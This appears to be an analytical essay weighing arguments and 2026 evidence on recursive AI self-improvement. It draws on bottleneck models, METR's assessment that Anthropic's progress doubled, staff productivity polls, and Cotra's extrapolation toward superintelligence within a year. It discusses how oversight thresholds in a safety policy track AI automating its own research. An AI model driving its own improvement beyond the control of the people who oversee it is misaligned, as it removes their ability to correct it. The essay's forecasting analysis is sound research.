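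His point about how long growth has to last is stronger. World population grew from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known model published in 1960 fitted the trend closely and projected an infinite population by 2026, but growth then slowed. An estimate of *r* from past data likewise describes only the improvements people have already made. An intelligence explosion would need *r* to stay above 1 while software improved many times over, and no existing data cover that range. Thorstad argues that nobody has yet given good enough reasons to expect an explosion, not that one is physically impossible.

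### When experiments need computing power

The best-developed objection to the model applies Chollet's bottleneck argument to computing power. AI researchers need chips to test their ideas by training models. In 2024, by one estimate, OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research computing power for experiments and other work that didn't directly produce a released model. If a million automated researchers had to share the same chips, most might spend their time waiting for their turn.

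How much this matters depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, *σ*. A common formula for research output, with equal weight on thinking (*L*) and computing power for experiments (*K*), is

output = (½*L*^*ρ* + ½*K*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = 1 − 1/*σ*.

Suppose *L* grows 1,000-fold and *K* stays the same. If *σ* is 2, researchers can largely make up for a shortage of chips by thinking more, and output rises 266-fold. As *σ* approaches 1, the increase approaches 32-fold. If *σ* is ½, output only doubles, and even a million-fold increase in *L* would barely raise it further.

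In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate *σ* from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which Whitfill and Wu both worked on, calls those findings inconclusive. The leading companies have been adding staff and chips at the same time, which makes it hard to tell what either would have achieved alone. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could randomly give some teams extra staff and others extra computing power. A cheaper option would be to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice as many researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

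Forethought gives several reasons to expect the bottleneck to ease. More efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. Researchers can also learn from small experiments. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Automated researchers with plenty of time to think could catch mistakes before running an experiment, choose more informative experiments and stop them as soon as the result was clear. They could also concentrate on methods that need little computing power, such as better prompts and tools.

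These are good reasons to expect some gain from extra researchers, but they don't show how large it would be. Forethought also suggests that each time computing power grew, researchers may have found easy improvements that worked only at the new scale. With a fixed stock of chips, they would run out of such improvements, and *r* could fall well below its historical value.

### What Yudkowsky's guess implies

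In 2017, Yudkowsky guessed that researchers who thought 1,000 times faster would advance AI about 50 times faster, so he accepted Chollet's premise that another part of the system becomes a limit. He expected the researchers to run less ambitious experiments that finished sooner and used less computing power, which is also one of Forethought's replies. But two very different rules fit his guess, so it gives little indication of how hard the limit is.

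One rule is a power law, in which the speed of progress is the speed of thought raised to the power 0.57, so researchers who thought a million times faster would make progress 2,500 times faster. If this rule also applied to the output of automated researchers, effort would accumulate in proportion to *A*^0.57 instead of *A*, and the growth rate would become *r* · *A*^(0.57 − 1/*r*). The value of *r* above which an explosion occurs would rise from 1 to about 1.8.

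The other rule is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to calculate how much a program gains from extra processors. If a fraction *p* of the work can go *n* times faster and the rest can't go faster at all, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − *p* + *p*/*n*).

If *n* is 1,000, a factor of 50 means *p* is about 98 per cent. The remaining 2 per cent would then limit progress to about 53 times its original speed, even if the researchers thought infinitely fast. An intelligence explosion would be impossible for any constant value of *r*. If *r* were 1, *A* would eventually grow linearly, as Chollet predicted, but about 53 times as fast as at the start.

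So Yudkowsky's guess is compatible with both an explosion and something close to Chollet's conclusion. Choosing between the rules would require data on speeds far beyond 1,000, which nobody has. The guess may also understate the effect of better software, which, unlike faster brains, often makes experiments cheaper.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky gave a reason to doubt that any limit would be as rigid as Amdahl's law suggests. An intelligent agent will look for ways around an obstacle, whereas a pile of uranium doesn't push out a control rod that someone has inserted. People and companies also look for ways around obstacles, and they sometimes fail. It would be a serious mistake to treat every bottleneck as permanent, but some might be.

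### Lambert's lossy loop

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains language models, uses Amdahl's law to defend a view much like Chollet's. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, he accepts that AI models are becoming central to AI development and that 2026 will bring rapid progress. But he expects the trend to look more linear than exponential in hindsight, because more effort is wasted as companies add more AI agents.

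Lambert describes a researcher who moves from writing code by hand to directing three or four agents, which is a large gain. Some people can make good use of 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks a day. This limit comes from human supervision, so it would disappear if an AI system could set the tasks itself, but Lambert thinks AI supervisors will soon have the same problem. Copies of one model also tend to produce similar ideas, so a thousand copies may repeat much of each other's work.

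He also thinks the part of research that machines can automate is too narrow. An agent can lower a model's error on a test, but good researchers have to make many improvements work together without damaging anything else. He recalls that many people expected "AutoML" programs to take over neural network design when he was a doctoral student, from 2017 to 2022, but the programs never changed his job. Company politics also slows research, because people will still decide who gets billions of dollars' worth of computing power.

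Lambert's account is more convincing than Chollet's general claim about complex systems, because Lambert identifies where effort is lost. But like Chollet in the 2017 essay, he doesn't estimate how much friction slows the loop. If 90 per cent of the effort were wasted at every stage, the loop would start ten times slower but could still accelerate. To keep progress roughly linear, the losses have to grow as the system improves. Lambert says they will, and duplicated work is a good reason to think so, but he gives too few examples to show that they would grow fast enough.

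### How long each generation takes

The model also assumes that improvements take effect immediately. But developers have to train a new system before it can help with the next one, and training can take months. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the time for one pass through the loop the "generation time" and shows that it determines which kinds of growth are possible.

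Suppose a generation always takes two months. A year then contains six generations, and *A* is still finite at the end of it, however large the improvements are. Now suppose the first generation takes six months, the second three, the third one and a half, and so on. Infinitely many generations would fit into a year, and *A* would become infinite even if each generation added only a fixed amount. *A* can therefore grow towards infinity by a definite date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero.

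Yudkowsky's 2013 example of the Chicago reactor shows how much delay matters in a feedback loop. The reactor's neutrons doubled every two minutes because a small share of them emerged only after a delay, and the reaction couldn't sustain itself without those. Yudkowsky calculated that if the prompt neutrons, which emerge almost immediately, had produced the same multiplication alone, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. That is 1,200 times faster with the same return on each neutron.

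Forethought expects training to get quicker. If developers made training 30 times more efficient, they could use part of the gain to finish in a third of the time and the rest to train a system with ten times as much effective computing power. They could also improve a system without retraining it, for example by giving it better tools. Ord agrees that generation times could fall, but he expects them to reach a minimum, ending the fastest phase of growth.

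That wouldn't necessarily make the growth slow. In economists' models, growth faster than exponential usually reaches infinity by a definite date, but Ord shows that this comes from the type of equation they use. If d*A*/d*t* = *A* log *A* and *A* starts at 2, it reaches about 7 after one unit of time, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three. It grows faster than any exponential but stays finite. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity. Equations that reach infinity can still describe part of the process, as an exponential can describe the early spread of an epidemic.

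He also points out that a model like the one above describes an explosion of efficiency, in which the same chips run more and more researchers of the same ability. Good imagined machines that became more intelligent. Ord regards the efficiency model as something of a lower bound, because the machines could also work on making themselves smarter whenever that was more productive. There is still no good model of that process, partly because there is no agreed unit of intelligence.

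### From "impossible" to "how strong"

By 2026, most of the argument was about how strong the feedback loop is. The World Commerce Review column *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* says that the intelligence explosion "has become a question of parameters". Yudkowsky had called for this change in 2013, asking both sides to write down their assumptions about returns so that historical evidence could refute some of them.

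Cunningham and colleagues have made the most explicit attempt to calculate the answer. They ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating without any growth in human labour or computing power. The condition is that three numbers multiply to more than 1:

- the return to research, which plays the part of *r*. They put it at about 1, because research effort and the efficiency of training methods have both roughly tripled each year.
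- the increase in research productivity from one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index.
- the number of index points that more efficient training adds. They use 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold improvement, which is about 4.5 points per doubling.

The second number therefore has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent per point. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from AI engineers' reports of their own productivity that it has been around 9 per cent since coding agents appeared. When training efficiency doubles, models gain 4.5 points and research becomes about 1.5 times as productive. With a return of 1, the next doubling needs twice as much effort, so it takes about a third longer than the last. This is very close to the row for *r* = 0.7 in the first table.

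On these figures, the loop isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself, but that result is sensitive to the assumptions behind it. The calculation assumes that training methods become three times as efficient each year, while published estimates range from 1.5-fold, for small models, to 10-fold. At 10-fold, with the same growth in effort, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would drop to about 7 per cent, below the estimated 9 per cent. The return would instead be lower than 1 if research effort has been growing faster than the calculation assumes. OpenAI has said that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding grew 100-fold in six months.

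Cunningham and colleagues also think the 9 per cent figure has been rising. In a METR note with the same title as the paper, Whitfill and Cunningham (2026) call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They considered shortages of data, chips and experiments, and did not find the evidence for any of these bottlenecks overwhelming.

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In a September 2026 guest post on the economist Noah Smith's blog, he estimates that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, it would need to be only about 1.7 times stronger. Naam relies heavily on evidence that AI systems do much worse at companies' real research tasks than benchmarks suggest. He expects AI to progress very fast compared with other technologies and eventually to improve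 itself without human help, but he doubts that this would run away without a major conceptual breakthrough.

There are good reasons not to rely on the exact multiple. Smith, who says he is agnostic, notes that Naam's case "necessarily rests on a lot of assumptions", and Naam says that he could be wrong and that the field needs better data. Any curve fitted to past results also describes the loop as it was at the time of those results. How fast the multiple is changing matters more than its size. If the loop's strength doubled every year, a gap of 5 to 10 times would close in two to three and a half years, but if its strength stayed the same, the gap would never close.

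Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI speeds up one part of the work until another part holds it back. If two steps each account for half the cost of training and AI makes one of them free, the total cost falls only by half. This is a precise form of Chollet's claim, and it would make an acceleration temporary unless AI learned to improve the other step too. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) considers several organizations that share their improvements, and finds that the group can be self-amplifying even if none of its members is. In this model, spreading the feedback loop across many organizations can make it stronger, whereas Chollet supposed that an explosion was less likely because the system that improves itself is civilization.

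### A loop that fizzles could still be fast

On 28 September 2026, more than 20 researchers warned that automating AI research could set off an intelligence explosion. They included neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, all writing in a personal capacity. According to Stan (2026), in *Hinton, Bengio and AI lab scientists warn of an intelligence explosion*, the researchers wrote that years of progress could happen in months or less. They cited tentative extrapolations in which AI could carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028, and said that a single company could then run a workforce equal to millions of top human researchers.

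The list of names shows that people who build these systems take the possibility seriously. It isn't evidence about the value of *r*, and the claim is only that an explosion could happen. But part of the warning doesn't depend on *r* being above 1. A company that suddenly had millions of automated researchers would speed up even if the feedback loop then weakened. In Forethought's example, the first doubling of software quality takes a month and *r* is 0.7, so the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress slows with each doubling, but after ten months the software is 32 times as good as it was at the start.

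Whether *r* is above or below 1 therefore matters less over the first year than the names "explosion" and "fizzle" suggest, though it matters much more later. Chollet could be right that the loop runs into diminishing returns and still be wrong to expect superhuman AI to take centuries. Smith makes a similar point about Naam's argument, writing that AI in 2040 will look "godlike" whether or not there is a singularity first.

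## AI research at Anthropic and OpenAI: the loop as measured in 2026

In 2017, Chollet wrote that brains "were never a significant bottleneck" in designing AI. Nobody could test the claim then, because a laboratory could add thinking to a project only by hiring more people. By 2026, Anthropic's models were writing most of its code and helping its researchers with other work. If Chollet was right, this extra thinking should not have sped up the company's progress much.

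### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The most thorough test so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the staff did the work of about two and a half full-time people. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. Anthropic didn't pay METR but gave it free use of its models.

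METR's main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

That figure depends on which models METR counted and how it analysed them. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 with its model Haiku 5.5, and that METR's is higher because it includes models Anthropic hasn't released. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives the results of METR's other analyses.

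| Estimate | Recent pace, relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's estimate with Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
| METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With other companies' models included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR offers two explanations for the 1.4 figure. Anthropic's index may have understated the company's earlier progress, which would exaggerate the acceleration. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make the comparison with other companies misleading. Only the first explanation would weaken the main finding.

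Unreleased models have a large effect on the slope of the trend. The Indian Express reports that METR had data on three, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a detailed commentary on the assessment, thezvi concedes that someone looking only at public models could argue for a single jump with Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate. This may be one reason Epoch AI's public index has kept rising in a straight line since late 2024. However, a few recent models that outsiders can't test are weak evidence for a trend.

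The tests also cover only part of what AI systems do. METR limits its conclusion to "well-specified tasks". Chan and Huamani explain in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that a computer or a language model can grade these automatically. Progress on "messy" tasks, which are harder to define, may have been slower. Anthropic's models are also approaching the top scores on many of its benchmarks, which makes further progress harder to measure. But METR notes that the index has sometimes understated a new model's real-world effects.

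### Where the extra speed came from

METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power Anthropic uses for training didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80 per cent, though it thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025.

If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. That is a large effect for something Chollet expected to make little difference. But the estimate depends on multiplying two uncertain numbers, and if progress is really only 1.3 times as fast, AI added only about a quarter of the old rate.

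METR's researchers had thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, because ideas get harder to find and AI progress depends so much on growing computing power. To double the pace, something else would have to grow remarkably fast. thezvi adds that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR is therefore unlikely to have simply found what it was looking for. Most of the team, but not all, agreed with the twofold estimate.

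Outsiders can't check the reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR says the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said publishing the causes of the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster. His reason is plausible, though it also serves the interests of a company about to sell shares. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions match his own, and that it is hard to say exactly how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's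 research.

METR also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. According to METR, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities before METR had reached any conclusion. Neither fact casts much doubt on the estimate of 1.9, which comes from test scores. The 80 per cent figure deserves less confidence because it is a judgement that relies on the evidence Anthropic withheld.

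METR also looked for the bottlenecks that Chollet thought inevitable. It considered limits on algorithms, data, and computing power for training and experiments, and found no evidence that any of them would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. METR says it isn't confident in this conclusion, and its view of particular bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. The finding also concerns only whether progress can continue, which is easier than for it to keep accelerating.

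### Twelve times as productive, twice as fast

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. According to The Indian Express, this was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Yet the models were improving only about twice as fast. Either the staff were exaggerating, or most of their extra productivity didn't turn into faster progress.

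There are good reasons to suspect exaggeration. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and because speeding up an employee doesn't speed up the whole company to the same degree. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) had criticized a staff survey for its small sample, framing and coarse questions, and noted that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt wanted to know what question had produced the fourfold gain Anthropic reported in the spring, and how long people had spent answering it.

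Programmers can misjudge even whether AI speeds them up or slows them down. METR ran a randomized trial in early 2025 in which experienced developers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had actually made them about 20 per cent slower. AI tools have improved a lot since then, so the result is weak evidence of how productive Anthropic's staff are now.

The gap between 12 and 2 doesn't by itself prove that the staff were wrong. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that researchers must have sped up by much more than a factor of two for overall progress to double. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the redacted evidence.

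First, AI models improve through more training compute as well as better software. Suppose each used to contribute half of the progress, and compute keeps growing at its old rate. For overall progress to become twice as fast, software progress has to become three times as fast. If software used to contribute two thirds, its progress has to become 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up is uncertain.

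Second, researchers need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, and that computing power stays fixed, the speed of software progress rises only with the square root of labour, so making progress two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour.

Third, faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner. A company that wants to maintain its new pace needs more labour each month, but its human workforce is still growing at about the old rate, so AI has to make up the difference. Cotra concludes that AI may now be multiplying researchers' labour by about ten, though she calls this very uncertain. She compares this to putting every researcher in a bubble where ten days pass for each day outside, rather than to hiring ten times as many people, which would achieve much less.

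Her result is close to the staff's own figure, but the agreement only modestly supports either one, because her assumptions allow a wide range of answers and the polls could be wrong for reasons unrelated to her argument.

METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) approached the question from another direction in July, using the amount of code that Anthropic's staff produced. Anthropic had reported that each contributor merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding, that AI didn't help with the other half, and that

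research output = √(code × other work).

Eight times the code and the same amount of other work gives √8, or about 2.8 times the output.

Kwa then varied the assumption about how well code can replace other work, and the result stayed between 2.75 and 2.91 over a wide range. If code is a poor substitute, researchers must be writing it very quickly to have produced eight times as much, which frees a lot of time for their other tasks. If it is a good substitute, the speed-up needed is smaller because they spend nearly all their time coding.

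In his model, if each piece of code were useful only with a fixed amount of other work, researchers could at most double their output of code, however fast they wrote it. An eightfold increase would therefore mean that the rest of their work isn't the kind of rigid bottleneck that Chollet's argument seems to need.

This holds only if the extra code is useful, and some of it probably isn't. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. AI models may use more lines to do the same job, and people ask for programs they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's colleagues at METR have made several such programs, including a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on one another. Kwa's estimate falls to about 2 when he allows for wordier code. His central estimate is 2.5, and he says that others at METR disagree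 with his modelling.

Kwa converts researchers' speed into the speed of research as a whole using a rule from Greenblatt, in which the speed of research rises with labour to the power 0.55 and computing power to the power 0.45. If computing power stays the same, researchers must become 3.5 times as productive for research to go twice as fast. The exponent for labour is close to the 0.57 that fits Yudkowsky's 2017 guess about researchers who think 1,000 times faster. Neither number comes from an experiment. If the rule is right, a true twelvefold gain should have made research almost four times as fast, above the top of METR's range.

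If instead both 12 and 2 are correct, the two rules that fitted Yudkowsky's guess can fit them too. The power law would now have an exponent of 0.28, and Amdahl's law would now apply with about 55 per cent of the work able to speed up.

| Researchers' speed-up | Progress under the power law | Progress under Amdahl's law |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 2 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 2.17 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 2.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 47 | 2.2 |

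Under the first rule, further gains in productivity would keep speeding up research, though with diminishing returns. Under the second, Anthropic has already gained nearly all the speedup it can get from faster researchers, unless they find a way to speed up the rest of the work. METR found no serious bottlenecks, which is some evidence against the second rule.

If the staff exaggerated their productivity gains, the bottlenecks are weaker than the table suggests. If they were really 3.5 times as productive, for example, Amdahl's law would limit progress to 3.3 times its old speed instead of 2.2. So anyone who cites the gap between 12 and 2 as evidence for Chollet's bottlenecks has to assume the self-reports are accurate. On either figure, speeding up the researchers doubled the pace, so their thinking must have been a significant bottleneck.

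### What Anthropic and OpenAI reported themselves

Anthropic's own estimates rose through 2026. In April, Anthropic said in the document it published with Mythos Preview that it was "well short of" a sustained doubling in its pace attributable to AI. It also said AI helped mainly with engineering and much less with research judgement, the skill a machine working alone would need most.

In June, Anthropic published more specific figures, which Tom's Hardware describes as self-reported and unaudited. Claude succeeded at 76 per cent of the hardest and vaguest coding tasks in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic also regularly tests how much each new model can speed up a piece of training code, and the speedup rose from about 3 times with Claude Opus 4 to about 52 times with Mythos Preview. The company put its overall acceleration at less than two times in the same period, which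 illustrates how little a large speedup in one well-defined task can speed up the whole process.

These estimates have practical consequences because of a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. As Cotra summarizes it, the company crosses the threshold when its overall progress is, or is about to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic wrote in its August risk report that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic had become less confident in that judgement because its models were reaching the top of its most concrete tests.

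METR saw a private version of the same report. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, that version put the central estimate just below two and said it was more likely too high than too low, but that exceeding two seemed plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. Describing 1.97 as "not yet" two is accurate but misleading.

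METR published a second document on 5 November, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thinks it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

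In September, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the document it published with Claude Opus 5.5, according to thezvi. By early November, it was warning investors in a filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. Whether she is right depends partly on whether one counts only AI's share of METR's central estimate, about 1.7, or the total, about 2. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stands relative to the policy.

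Anthropic also keeps an automation index. It said in September that Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to classify the work, so the index has the weakness of any self-assessment. It also measures only how much work Claude leads, not how important that work is. If people still do the hardest tenth of the research and everything else has to wait for it, the index could reach 90 per cent while research speeds up only modestly.

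OpenAI has published less about its overall pace. In September it announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still set the priorities, and Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. No outside organization has examined OpenAI's rate of progress as METR examined Anthropic's, so the twofold figure applies only to Anthropic.

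### Superintelligence within a year

Cotra concludes that if the acceleration compounds, a "naive extrapolation" leads to superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people, within a year. She considers METR's assessment the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years.

A simplified model, not her own, shows how a doubling can lead to such a short deadline. In it, Anthropic has just made as much progress in one year as used to take two, and each further step of that size doubles the pace again. The next step would take six months, the one after that three months and the third six weeks. All the remaining steps would then fit into a single year, as with Ord's shrinking generation times.

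If the pace instead stayed at twice the old rate, Anthropic would make two years' worth of progress in each of the next two years. METR's main estimate compares two average rates, so it can't show whether the pace changed once or is still rising.

Some other evidence suggests that it is still rising. METR says some growth rates have increased in recent months, and the staff's reported gains have roughly tripled since March. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, extrapolated Anthropic's automation data and found that Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027 and might do almost all of it by the end of that year. But the automated share of work can't exceed 100 per cent, and the last tasks to be automated are likely to be the hardest, so the trend in the early months is a poor basis for predicting the later stages of automation.

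Cotra's third step also weakens her extrapolation. Because ideas get harder to find, the staff's reported gains could keep growing while progress on the index stayed linear. The pace will rise further only if help from AI grows faster than the difficulty of the research. Cunningham and colleagues and Naam doubted that the loop was strong enough for that, but they wrote before METR's assessment. A loop that has recently doubled Anthropic's pace may be stronger than the one they studied.

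Training time could also slow the process. Anthropic's three unreleased models finished training about a month or two apart, but each may have taken much longer than that from start to finish. To complete one step in six weeks and the next in three, Anthropic would have to train and deploy each generation faster than it appears to do now, or find large improvements that don't need new training.

METR concludes more cautiously that there is a significant risk that further progress will lead to faster acceleration, and adds that it may be missing important bottlenecks. That may be enough to base a safety policy on, since a company that waits for proof that progress is compounding could have only months left to respond.

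### Iron that makes iron

Dean Ball, who recently joined OpenAI but writes his newsletter Hyperdimensional in a personal capacity, distinguishes two kinds of recursion. In weak recursion, a technology is an important input to making more and better versions of itself. Iron Age smiths used iron tools to make more iron, and railways carried the materials for new railways. In strong recursion, a technology plans and builds its successor by itself. Ball writes that this has never happened, as far as anyone knows, and that even people don't design better brains for their children.

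Ball considers METR's assessment good evidence of weak recursion and sees almost no evidence of the strong kind. He notes that Anthropic's models are improving faster on "well-specified tasks" and suspects that people are doing the specifying, but he misunderstands the phrase. METR uses it to describe the tests that measure the models, not to indicate who directs the research. METR's interviews are much better evidence for his conclusion. Anthropic's staff said that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, and METR found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own. But researchers also mentioned "signs of life", which suggested that such contributions might come soon.

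Ball also questions what METR's result on computing power shows. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but AI companies also need computing power to run their models, and they have expanded that capacity enormously since 2025. He describes the loop as "bounded by the capital its builders can marshal". He reports similar doubts from David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, both speaking for themselves. The critics complained that the redactions leave the study without enough evidence, and that spending on computing power is growing even faster than Anthropic's capabilities and seems to be driving them.

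The critics are right that money matters, but steady growth in spending can't explain a change of pace. If training compute tripled every year both before and after October 2025, that growth would help explain the old rate but not the doubling. Spending on running AI models did accelerate. But when a company pays for computing power to run AI agents that write its code, it is paying for AI to do the work, so that spending is how AI contributes rather than a separate explanation.

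But the same spending is evidence against a self-sustaining loop. If Anthropic has to buy twice as much computing power each time it wants to speed up, its progress depends on investors, chip factories and power stations, which can't double what they supply every few weeks. The sceptics' point, though weak against METR's finding, is therefore a stronger reply to Cotra's extrapolation.

Kwa shows that money and AI together could still speed up research a great deal. In his example, Anthropic's computing power grows eightfold over two years while its researchers become 3.5 times as productive. By Greenblatt's rule, these inputs would support research at about five times the earlier pace. Anthropic's threshold counts only AI's contribution to that speedup, which would be just enough to reach it.

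Of these readings, Ball's is closest to Chollet's claim that AI will join civilization's existing loop. In both accounts, people set the goals, machines are among their tools, and the process draws on an economy much larger than any one system. METR's findings at Anthropic fit that description. But Ball thinks weak recursion could make AI capabilities rise faster over the coming year than they ever have, whereas Chollet expected the loop to continue at a roughly linear pace for centuries.

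Cotra could still be right about the next year even if Ball describes the present correctly, because her extrapolation needs only weak recursion at the start, as long as it produces models that can take over more of the research. Ball's examples don't help to judge whether that will happen, since better iron never made a hammer more able to run the forge. If Anthropic's index is right, Claude already leads about a quarter of the company's AI research and development, up from almost nothing six months earlier.
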